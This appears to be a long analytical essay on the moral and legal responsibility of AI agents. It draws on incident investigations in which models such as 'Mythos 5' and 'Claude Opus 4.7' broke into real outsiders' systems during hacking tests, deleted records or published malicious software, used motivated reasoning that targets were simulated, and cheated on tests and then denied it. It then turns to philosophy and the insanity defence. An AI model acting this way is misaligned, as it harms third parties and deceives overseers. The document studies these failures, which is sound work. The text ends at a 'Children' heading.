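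If these answers were plain reports of a belief, the belief grew firmer as the evidence against it accumulated. The answers also depended on who was supposed to be reading. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not see, admissions of possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Anthropic describes the effect as not large, but thinks it suggests that the model withholds such concerns when it communicates with humans. It is also possible that the model learned from human writing that people are franker in diaries than in reports to their employers. It might then produce more admissions after the word "private" without having withheld anything before.

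When Mythos 5 gave a chance of real harm, such as 10 per cent, the researchers sometimes asked why it was carrying on. In 56 per cent of these exchanges, it replied that the environment was certainly simulated and that there was no risk. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it gave a 5 per cent probability that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, although nothing else had happened in between. Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one of them can't be an honest report of what the model believed.

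The UK study also found that a model's answers could conflict with its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary Mythos 5 was working from, each suggesting or stating that the owner of the software project was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. With all 16, it still went on attacking, or preparing to, in every run. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that a real person would suffer.

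The size of this gap depended partly on the wording. Only three of the models showed it clearly when the question was simply whether the owner was real. The answers to that question also contained many bad arguments. For example, Mythos 5 would infer that the project's owner must be a program because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all favouring the conclusion that the owner was simulated, and they call this a form of motivated reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the owner was in fact real, and people rarely need a bad argument for a true conclusion. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so inability is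 unlikely to be the explanation.

Models can also give false answers about their own conduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an earlier set of hacking tests by the same institute. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, so an investigator who had only their answers would have cleared most of them.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

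An investigator can avoid relying on a model's remarks about itself by watching what it does when the facts in front of it change. Kenton and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese test of agency works in a similar way. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers went back to a chosen action, edited what the model had just read, let it continue, and repeated this many times. When they let it run for several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies from the outside world so that nobody was harmed.

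They chose action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit itself to publishing the software. In some reruns they added signs that the systems were real, such as details from a genuine certificate, and in others signs that they were fake. At action 67, the signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took a harmful step stayed at about 45 per cent whichever evidence it had seen. At action 58, the share in which it took a harmful step stayed between roughly 74 and 89 per cent. In one run the model remarked that this looked like either the real repository or a very complete imitation, and carried on.

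The researchers then added a single line to the previous output, stating outright that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, but in 22 per cent of the runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The two results fit two explanations. Mythos 5 may have cared about real harm all along but avoided only those targets it was sure were real, or it may have responded to a blunt, recent statement much as it would to an order. Another of Anthropic's experiments gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model must not touch any system its task did not name. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own work came in between, and in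 40 per cent when three turns did. A person who understood why the rule mattered would not normally become so much less likely to follow it within three steps.

The UK results make the blunt statement look less decisive. In their most extreme version, Järviniemi and colleagues kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Placement may explain the difference, since their section was in a long summary of earlier work and Anthropic's line was in the output the model had just received. The attack was also further along in the UK case. Either way, it is too simple to say that the model stops when it knows the target is real.

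Rerunning also has limits. The edited transcript already contains the model's earlier misconduct, so some of what follows may be the model continuing that pattern. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify most of the results, and its researchers could not check every classification by hand. The most awkward limit is that reruns are simulations, so a model that calls its surroundings fake during one is right. When Anthropic staged complete imitations of the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, but it did not treat both the systems and the people as real in its chain of thought in any of those harmful runs. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replays because it recognised simulations too readily. In their wider set of staged tests, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were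 fabricated. Investigators can't ethically let a model attack real strangers, and they will learn less from staged tests as models get better at recognising them.

### Reading the activations

As a language model processes its input, it produces long series of numbers called activations, which researchers can try to read directly. In a simple example, Arghal and colleagues used programs to recover a rough map of a maze from a model's activations. Anthropic used two more ambitious tools. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of English meant to describe its content. The other measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation found just before a given word, such as "perhaps". If the resemblance is close but the model writes nothing like "perhaps", it may be representing a doubt that it does not express.

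The Mythos 5 transcript contained some hints of this. The model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, or 19 per cent, the autoencoder's description contained a sign that something was real, though the surrounding text had no such language. In one case, the model was writing about a simulated payment page while the description referred to a real one having loaded. The second tool found words of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control text.

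Anthropic rightly treats this as weak evidence, because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Some of its descriptions of the follow-up answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may have simply described the text rather than detected bad faith. Such signals were also rare, appearing in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Even an accurate description would leave open whether the model believed what it was representing. A juror considering whether a defendant is lying has the thought "he is lying" in mind without yet believing it. Similarly, an activation that means "this is real" could represent a possibility the model was considering only to dismiss it.

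Anthropic's researchers put the most trust in a model's chain of thought and its answers to questions, because people have the most practice interpreting them. But the mimicry problem affects these two kinds of evidence most. Evidence from reruns and activations depends less on the model's own account of itself, though small choices in how the researchers set up these tests can change the results.

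### Two other models and two other mistakes

Anthropic studied two of the other incidents in the same depth, and the models in them seem to have gone wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After a long, unsuccessful attack on the right target, it came across a real company with almost the same name, broke in, copied user data and deleted records. It never called this a simulation, and its chain of thought described a real website with real users. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. But 75 per cent of the time, it also said that it had permission to be there. The explanation it rated most likely was that the real company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

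The reruns support this. At the point of attack, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's site in about 69 per cent of unedited runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those runs the model read the site without changing anything. A firmer note in the instructions reduced the figure to zero. So the conduct of Opus 4.7 depended much more on whether it appeared to have permission than on evidence that the target was real. It was still careless about permission, raising the issue in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. But when the researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

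The other model was an internal research system about as capable as Mythos 5. When its assigned target shut down partway through, it found itself on the internet and, unlike Mythos 5, investigated at length whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had labelled 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy that saw the items one at a time labelled 66 per cent that way. It then broke into a neighbouring system, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

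In July Anthropic singled out that decision as the behaviour it most wanted to see, and was somewhat encouraged that it came from the newest of the three models. But when researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised that the target was real, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. It never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. The recognition mattered, but it was mostly luck that the model stopped in the original run, and anyone judging it by that run alone would have judged it too favourably. It did better when the researchers rewrote the instructions to let it give up without penalty. In those runs it gave up every time soon after losing its target.

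Anthropic has so far examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less closely. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times. It also broke into a stranger's system, and only about 1 per cent of its reasoning passages mentioned that the machines might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise.

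A log of unauthorised entries would look broadly similar for all these models, but the experiments distinguish a system that carried on despite increasing signs that its target was real from one that accepted the target was real and assumed it had permission. The same distinction can change the verdict for a human intruder, and here it rests on evidence that others can reproduce. The experiments are real progress on inner states that Rajcic and Søgaard thought too finely divided for anyone to measure.

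### Who has checked

Most of these findings come from the company that built the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its reading of the chain of thought. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The UK institute reached its own conclusions, though it worked closely with Anthropic and shared findings with it.

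METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate the four incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff. The UK institute was also sharing its transcripts with METR. A search in early December 2026 found no METR report on any of these incidents. METR had published other work on Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's August report, and METR (2026) summarised tests of how well a newer model could do AI research.

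### From behaviour to belief

At their best, the four methods can establish what would have changed the behaviour. A plain statement that the machine was live would have kept Mythos 5 from its original plan, at least if it had come at the right moment. A notice refusing access would have prevented most of what Opus 4.7 did. A developer can use such findings to decide what to repair, and a court could use them to judge whether a particular warning would have prevented the harm. Strictly speaking, they describe how the model tends to behave, not what happened on the night in question, because each rerun may turn out differently by chance.

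Whether Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation is only partly an empirical question. On one well-known view, believing something just means being disposed to speak and act as if it were true. But Mythos 5's dispositions conflict. It wrote that everything was simulated, admitted possible harm more often when told that the answer was private, and behaved much the same whichever way the ordinary evidence pointed. Likewise, a man may insist that his brakes are fine but still avoid steep hills, and there may be no good answer to what he really believes. On a rival view, a belief is an inner representation that the system treats as true. Looking for such a representation means examining the activations, which have so far given only hints. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

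Moral understanding is even harder to verify. A model that says an attack would harm a real person and then attacks may still understand that the attack is wrong, since human adults often do what they know to be wrong. With a person, we would look for reluctance beforehand or remorse afterwards, but a language model can produce the words for both by imitating human writing. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that a real attack would not be acceptable just before it reasoned its way to a simulated one. That sequence could come from a troubled conscience or from imitating descriptions of one.

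None of the experiments measured anything that theorists agree is a sign of feeling. The dentist's investigator would face the same limits. With enough reruns, she could probably establish whether a notice on the login page would have kept the contest agent out, but she could not tell the dentist whether the agent had known it was doing wrong.

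## Must an agent understand morality, or be conscious, to deserve blame?

The dentist may not need to know that. If blame requires only a certain indifference to other people, the investigator's reruns can help decide whether the agent deserves it. If it requires moral understanding, she has much more to find out. If it requires a capacity to suffer, there may be no test that can reveal whether the agent has one. Philosophers have defended each of these requirements, often with different senses of responsibility in mind.

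### Zombies as wrongdoers

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that only a being with feelings can be a moral agent. She borrows the zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. A zombie could betray a friend or give to charity as we do, but Véliz denies that it would be a moral agent. She regards algorithms as partial zombies, because they do some of what we do and feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

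1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and this takes an understanding of what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt some pain and pleasure.
3. Algorithms feel neither.
4. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents, and blaming them makes no sense.

If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moves because of her pain. The experiences need not match, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by knowing what pain is like. Véliz also thinks feeling supplies the motive to act morally, following David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not. On her view, a value is only an item on a list for a system that feels nothing, perhaps with a number for its weight. She adds that psychopaths can report moral arguments without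 being moved by them, so intelligence alone does not produce moral agency.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That no longer fits language models, which often change what they do when people give them reasons in ordinary English. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, mostly left a real company's website alone in reruns with a notice that it was not allowed access. Véliz could reply that the notice was just another instruction. Her main argument still holds either way, because she denies that even a perfect zombie is a moral agent, and a perfect zombie would also change its behaviour when given a reason.

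She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel. This is a reasonable working assumption. However, a court applying her requirement would exempt an AI agent because it presumed the agent felt nothing, not because it had found this to be true.

Véliz also warns that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build and run them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk about algorithms, but it is not evidence about whether they are moral agents. Blaming the contest agent would not have to excuse the software firm either, since two burglars can both be to blame for one burglary.

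### The reply from other minds

Fabio Tollon objects to any requirement that we could not apply to one another. In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019), he argues against the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that only an act caused by an internal mental state, such as an intention, can be a moral action. Tollon raises the problem of other minds, which is that we can only infer such states in one another. If moral agency required verified inner states, humans would not be moral agents, and he holds that any theory with that result must be wrong. He concludes that we should judge machines by what they do.

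We rely on behaviour to judge whether something is a moral agent, but it does not follow that the right behaviour is enough to make it one. A shopkeeper judges a banknote by its paper and watermark because he cannot check directly that the central bank issued it, but a perfect forgery is still a forgery. Johnson and Véliz can likewise say that a moral agent must have certain inner states, and that behaviour is our usual evidence for them. Because of the mimicry problem, behaviour is also weaker evidence of these states in a language model than in a human.

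Tollon's own standard is very easy to meet. It keeps Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity and adaptability, replaces autonomy with independence from human control, and requires that the agent's actions can cause moral good or harm. A police dog that attacks the wrong man counts as a moral agent by this standard. Tollon qualifies this by distinguishing identifying the source of a moral act from holding that source responsible. But the dentist already knows that the contest agent was the source of the harm, and wants to know whether to blame it.

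### A robot that feels nothing

Jen Semler, one of Véliz's former doctoral students, replies to her more directly. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines that engineers ask a group of philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any ability except consciousness. Semler argues that the project could succeed, because none of the four main capacities that moral agency requires depends on feeling.

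A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, which involves having beliefs and desires. These often don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country even when she isn't thinking about it, and she acts on that belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. A moral agent also needs moral concepts, including the concept of pain. A robot without consciousness would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

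The robot must also respond to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short path, injuring a bystander, or by a longer path that injures nobody. He must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the short path, and be able to change his decision because of it. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, he may know that causing pain is wrong but have trouble telling from people's faces that they are in pain. Semler argues that a system could do all three without feeling anything, though it might have to rely more on descriptions and reasoning than we do.

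The last capacity is moral understanding. Someone who only looked up answers in a moral rulebook would lack it. Semler describes this capacity using the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case.

Véliz would say that this is not real understanding unless the robot has at least some experience of pain. Semler replies that our own experience often contributes little to our understanding. Having sometimes felt sad does not give a woman an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed it did. We also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

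These examples are not conclusive, because everyone in them has felt something, as Semler admits, and a person thinking about an octopus may be relying on a vague memory of pain. But Semler is right that Véliz needs to explain why a little experience should make so much difference. Her requirement is most plausible for cruelty, which is wrong largely because of how it feels to the victim. It is less plausible for the loss of the dentist's records. One can explain why deleting them was wrong by mentioning forgotten allergies, broken confidences and other people's property, and having once had toothache adds little to the explanation. Véliz might answer that these things matter only because someone will eventually suffer, and that a system without feelings cannot see why anything matters, which would make the disagreement mostly about motivation.

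Semler notes that people sometimes do the right thing without expecting any pleasant feeling from it, and argues that an agent without feelings could still want others to be well off. Whether it could want anything depends on what a desire is. *Artificial Persons* (2026) addresses this problem in defending the view that an AI system without feelings could have the "two moral powers", one of which involves an effective desire to act on principles of justice. The paper argues that because some theories of desire require feeling and others do not, they provide no evidence either way about whether the moral powers require feeling.

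Experiments on AI systems also cannot settle whether responsibility depends on subjective experience. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes this point, and treats the question as partly about what we ought to count as a complete moral agent. Suppose Semler's robot injures someone, admits that this was wrong, explains why and offers compensation. Two people could agree about everything the robot did, and even that it felt nothing, but still disagree about whether to blame it.

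Defenders of a consciousness requirement might make more progress by asking what blame is. If it is a form of resentment that calls for guilt in return, a being that cannot feel guilt is a poor target for it. Semler accepts that the argument about the robot does not affect theories of responsibility based on emotion. These theories probably offer the best remaining case for a consciousness requirement, but only for the kinds of blame that involve such emotions.

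Even if the requirement is rejected, existing AI systems may still not deserve blame. In his doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), Semler argued that the AI systems of the time had no mental states and only minimal moral competence. Models have since become far better at explaining why something is wrong, but it is less clear that they have become equally good at acting accordingly.

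### Stating a reason and acting on it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential account of what it takes to respond to reasons. *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) summarises this type of view as holding that people act freely if they are suitably receptive and reactive to the reasons for and against what they do, including moral reasons. Being receptive means recognising the reasons, and being reactive means acting on them. Neither requires deliberation, since a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in without thinking is still responding to a reason.

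Suppose a model can explain why it should not break into a stranger's computer, but often breaks in anyway. Its failure to act on what it understands does not by itself excuse it. A man who sincerely says that adultery is wrong and then has an affair is still to blame, even though he knew better. Fischer and Ravizza allow for such people by requiring more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but it only has to be capable of acting on a good reason to do otherwise in some possible situation. A model that sometimes acted on moral reasons could therefore meet their requirements.

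It is harder to tell whether a moral reason moved Mythos 5 at all. In the UK institute's tests, it carried on despite repeated clarifications that the project's owner was a real outsider, but mostly held back once the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack. It seems to have responded more to orders than to the interests of the person who would suffer. The evidence is mixed, though, because in Anthropic's reruns it dropped its original plan when told plainly that a machine was live, which was a fact rather than an order.

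Investigators could test whether an agent responds to harm or only to instructions by varying harm and permission independently. In one simulation, the contest rules might allow the agent to use any computer it found, but the only one available would be running a dialysis machine. In another, the rules would forbid it to use a spare computer that nobody needed. An agent that held back only when the rules told it to would be responding to instructions. If an agent also left the dialysis computer alone, and gave sensible weight to harm in a range of new cases, it would probably meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard.

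List sets three conditions for responsibility. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge its options morally, and have the control to choose between them. The contest agent faced such a choice when it found the dentist's computer. It also seems to have had control in an ordinary sense, since it could have carried on with less computing power. A model that states moral reasons correctly has at least part of the ability to judge, though it might be repeating what people usually say about such cases.

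List's conditions are harder to apply to a model whose judgments make no difference to its actions. On the more sensible reading, an agent must be able to choose in light of its judgment, and a model that never did so under any circumstances would fail. If the conditions are read separately, the model might meet all three, since it can judge and it can choose, but there would be little point in requiring both abilities if they could be entirely disconnected. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents, there is an arrangement for transferring liability, or both.

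### The ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, require less than moral competence for blameworthiness. Their example is Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He usually obeys traffic rules because it is profitable, but breaks them when nobody is looking. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive around the man, and turning back would take time. It is dark, and his passengers are deep in conversation. He runs the man over.

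Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal as Travis. It has learned that following the rules usually increases profit, but that breaking them is more efficient when nobody is watching. It detects the man, registers that its passengers are not paying attention, works out that driving on would be most profitable, and drives on. We would call Travis ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that the word applies literally to Tesber too.

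They rely on an account of blame by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. It makes blame depend on quality of will, meaning the regard for others that someone's behaviour expresses, and explains this regard in terms of desires. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for a bad act if the act happened because it lacked an intrinsic desire for something good. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.
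2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires, such as its desire for profit.
3. It has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. Its lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.
5. Tesber is therefore blameworthy.

Several theories of desire allow that a taxi could have desires. On a common theory, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one thinks will bring it about. On another, a desire is a state whose function, fixed by evolution, learning or design, is to cause such behaviour. Tesber could have desires in either sense. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves identify intrinsic desires with part of a system that learns from rewards. On their view, if Ella smiles whenever Louis gets a dance step right, and her smiles make him more likely to repeat it, then Louis wants her to smile. Tesber also learns from rewards. Only the theory that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure might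 exclude Tesber, and Altehenger and colleagues say that even this theory cannot rule out desires in AI systems until scientists know what produces feeling.

Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory gives less reason to attribute desires to the contest agent, because the agent's weights were frozen when it broke in and it was no longer learning from rewards. On their theory, it may have had no intrinsic desires that night. It would more plausibly count as having desires if a desire is a tendency to act.

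An agent's lack of a desire explains what it did only if it could easily have had that desire and would then have acted differently. A farmer can explain a crop failure by the lack of rain, because it could easily have rained. The farmer can't explain it by aliens' failure to bring eternal life to everything on Earth, although that would also have saved the crops. Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, and it would then have stopped, so its lack of that desire explains why it didn't. Similarly, the contest agent's indifference to other people's property explains why it broke into the dentist's computer if it would have left the computer alone had its developer trained it to care. Its indifference doesn't explain the break-in if it would have made the same mistake anyway because it took the computer for contest equipment.

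Altehenger and colleagues have a mild form of blame in mind. It involves judging the agent negatively, for example as ruthless or selfish, and disapproving of what it did. It does not include resentment or justify punishment. They think it is still worthwhile because it lets us protest, show which norms we accept, and start a conversation about the act, even if only with other people.

One objection is that dogs and toddlers also lack a desire to avoid killing people, so the account would make them blameworthy too. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents dogs and toddlers from having such a sophisticated desire, so its absence does not explain what they do, whereas engineers could easily have given it to Tesber. This is an odd reason to blame Tesber, because it makes blame depend on how easily someone else could have improved the agent. A heating controller that learns from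 feedback to keep fuel bills low would deserve blame for letting a baby get cold if an engineer could easily have made it value the baby's comfort. Altehenger and colleagues also accept that even if toddlers were blameworthy in so mild a sense, it might not matter much.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots are like victims of manipulation, because other people have designed their characters. Altehenger and colleagues have a better answer, which is that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though that history might make it unfair to punish him. The same reply works for an AI agent whose indifference comes from its training, so long as calling it indifferent leads to nothing harsher.

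Véliz denies that an algorithm can have desires or a quality of will. Altehenger and colleagues reject this in a footnote with little argument, and their brief treatment obscures a difference between Travis and Tesber. Travis presumably knows what it is for a man to die and disregards it, whereas Tesber may represent the man only as an obstacle that affects its profits. Both lack a good desire, but ruthlessness usually suggests disregarding something one understands, and by that standard Tesber is dangerous but not ruthless. The account still gives us a fair way to describe a stable lack of concern for other people, which is useful whether or not we call it blame.

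### Being able to answer

According to Altehenger and colleagues, Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. A victim who demands an explanation might get one from the contest agent within seconds. But an explanation is of little use if it is unrelated to why the agent acted, and models sometimes give different answers depending on the expected reader. Smith's version of answerability makes the problem more precise by requiring that an act reflect the agent's own judgments about reasons.

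Investigators can partly check an agent's explanation of what it did. If the agent says it broke into the dentist's computer because it was short of computing power, they can rerun the night with plenty of computing power and see whether it still breaks in. If it does, its explanation was probably false or incomplete. If it doesn't, the shortage did affect its behaviour, though this doesn't show that the agent considered the shortage a good enough reason. A person who gave the same explanation could go on to defend the decision or admit that it was indefensible. The agent can write either response, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent means it than whether a person does.

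### Knowing that it was me

An agent might understand morality and respond to reasons but fail to realise that it is the one doing wrong. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think this is the main obstacle to treating AI systems as responsible agents. They say a responsible agent must be able to bring to mind what it is doing, whether it is right or wrong, what the consequences may be, and what else it could do. They see no difficulty in principle with consequences and alternatives, since AI systems already predict the effects of different actions. They also think a program can represent right and wrong by assigning a verdict to each action in each set of circumstances. This would not meet Semler's standard, since a rulebook could do the same.

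Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller are less confident about awareness of one's own act. Suppose that during an epidemic, the authorities hand out a substance that changes the colour of infected people's noses. Marta takes it and looks in the mirror, but a sudden shift in the light misleads her and she sees no change. She sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that we would not hold her responsible, because she lacks a first-person representation of her act, the sort she would express with the word "I".

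This gives Marta an excuse rather than an exemption, because she can normally think about herself in this way. An AI system that could never do so would be exempt. Engineers could not solve the problem simply by giving the system more information. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine two robots, C3PO and R2D2, in the same room. Each knows every fact about the room, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping, but might still not know which robot it is.

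This could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose two copies of the contest agent are working that night, and both receive an alert that a copy has deleted a folder on a dentist's computer. Each might understand the alert without knowing whether it was the copy that deleted the folder. An investigator could send such an alert to the copy that did it and see whether it stops and tries to restore the folder, or starts looking for an intruder. If it reliably told its own acts from those of other copies, this would be good evidence of a state that functions like first-person representation.

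Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open what first-person representation is, and whether the functional state is enough depends on the answer. Some philosophers explain first-person representation by appealing to conscious experience, which would bring back Véliz's requirement in another form. Sebastián links it to self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions for their own survival, and sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not do this. Others deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, much of the reluctance to treat AI systems as responsible agents is unjustified.

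Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also consider the objection that an AI system cannot understand what makes an act wrong. They reply that GPT-3, an early language model, could already hold an intelligible conversation, so such systems might be able to hold a moral one too. This reply is the weakest part of their argument, because the mimicry problem makes intelligible conversation poor evidence of understanding.

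### How the requirements compare

These philosophers are trying to justify several different responses. Calling a driverless taxi ruthless requires less of it than resenting it or making it answer for a death, so an AI agent could meet one requirement and fail another. The table gives the state that each position requires, how far investigators could check for it, and in what sense the agent would then be responsible.

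| Position | What must be present | Can anyone check it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Véliz | A capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and perhaps moral emotions | No, without a settled theory of consciousness | Accountability |
| Tollon | Interaction, adaptation, independence from human control, and acts that do moral good or harm | Yes, by observation | The system is the source of the act, but blame is a further question |
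| Semler | Intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding | Largely, by testing it on new cases, if functional states are enough | Praise and blame, though not practices that depend on the agent's feelings |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Regular recognition of reasons, including moral ones, and some capacity to act on them | Largely, by varying harm and permission in reruns | Accountability, if the agent also had the relevant knowledge |
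| List | A morally significant choice, the ability to judge it, and control over it | Choice and control, mostly; judgment, only in part | Fitness to be held responsible |
| Altehenger and colleagues | Intrinsic desires, and a missing good desire that explains the act | Partly, by reruns, if desires are functional states | Attributability only |
| Smith on answerability | Judgments about reasons that the act reflects | Partly, by comparing the agent's explanations with reruns | Answerability, which Smith considers the only kind of moral responsibility |
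| Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller | Control, knowledge, and awareness of the act as one's own | The functional part, yes; any conscious part, no | Accountability, including deserved praise and blame |

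## How does the law treat offenders with impaired minds, and does that carry over to AI?

For centuries, criminal courts have had to judge people who killed under a delusion, as young children, or without any feeling for the victim, even though philosophers haven't agreed on what blame requires. Some of these people planned as well as anyone else. The rules that judges and legislatures made for them are the closest thing the law has to a policy for a capable agent whose moral understanding is in doubt.

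### The insanity defence

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten fatally shot Edward Drummond in the back. Doctors testified that M'Naghten had delusions and could not control acts connected with them, and the jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity. After debating the verdict, the House of Lords asked the judges to explain the law. Their answers, in *M'Naghten's Case*, became the English test of insanity and the model for many others.

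Under the test, jurors must presume that every defendant is sane and has enough reason to be responsible for his crimes, until the contrary is proved. To rebut this presumption, the defence must show that a disease of the mind caused a defect of reason, so that the defendant either did not know "the nature and quality of the act he was doing" or did not know that it was wrong. A man who attacks his brother with an axe, thinking that he is splitting logs, has the first kind of defence.

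The judges added that if someone has a delusion about one matter but is otherwise sane, a court should treat them as if the delusion were true. Someone who kills a man he wrongly believes is attacking him therefore escapes punishment, because he would have been acting in self-defence. But he would be punished for killing a man he wrongly believes ruined his reputation, because killing for revenge would be a crime even if the belief were true.

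This rule is hard to apply to Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that published malicious software during a test and kept writing that the internet was simulated. The software would have harmed nobody if that had been true, but the rule protects only people who really hold the belief, and Anthropic's researchers found conflicting evidence about what Mythos 5 believed. The judges also required a disease of the mind, which separates a delusion from a convenient assumption. Jurors have some idea how ill a man must be to think his grocer is an assassin, but no comparable sense of what a language model should find hard to believe.

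US states also disagree about what "wrong" means. In the Supreme Court case *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), Justice Elena Kagan counted 16 states that take it to mean illegal, while others take it to mean immoral. She repeated an example from an earlier judge, Benjamin Cardozo, about a mother who kills her baby under the delusion that God has ordered it. The mother knows that the law forbids the killing, so she is guilty if "wrong" means illegal but has a defence if it means immoral.

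The choice would matter even more for an AI agent. Current language models can usually state that entering a stranger's computer without permission is a crime, and investigators can test whether an agent uses this information. If knowing that an act is illegal were enough, the contest agent might well count as sane, but if the agent must know that the act is immoral, a court would have to take a side in the dispute about moral understanding.

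Section 4.01 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from 1962, excuses more people. It applies to a person who, because of mental disease or defect, "lacks substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct is criminal (or wrongful, in an alternative wording) or to conform to the law. The incapacity need not be total, and "appreciate" suggests more than being able to recite a rule. The test also covers people who know they are doing wrong but cannot stop. Most federal courts used some form of it until Congress replaced it in 1984, according to the US Department of Justice's *Insanity—Prior Law*.

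Mythos 5 usually had the capacity to conform, even though in the UK AI Security Institute's replays it would say that an attack was out of bounds and then carry on with it. When the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it mostly held back.

The Code also excludes from its definition of disease any abnormality "manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise anti-social conduct". Without this exclusion, a defendant could cite a long criminal record as proof of an illness, then use that illness to excuse the crimes. The same circular argument is tempting with AI agents, because the harm a model did is often the only sign that something is wrong with it.

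### Children

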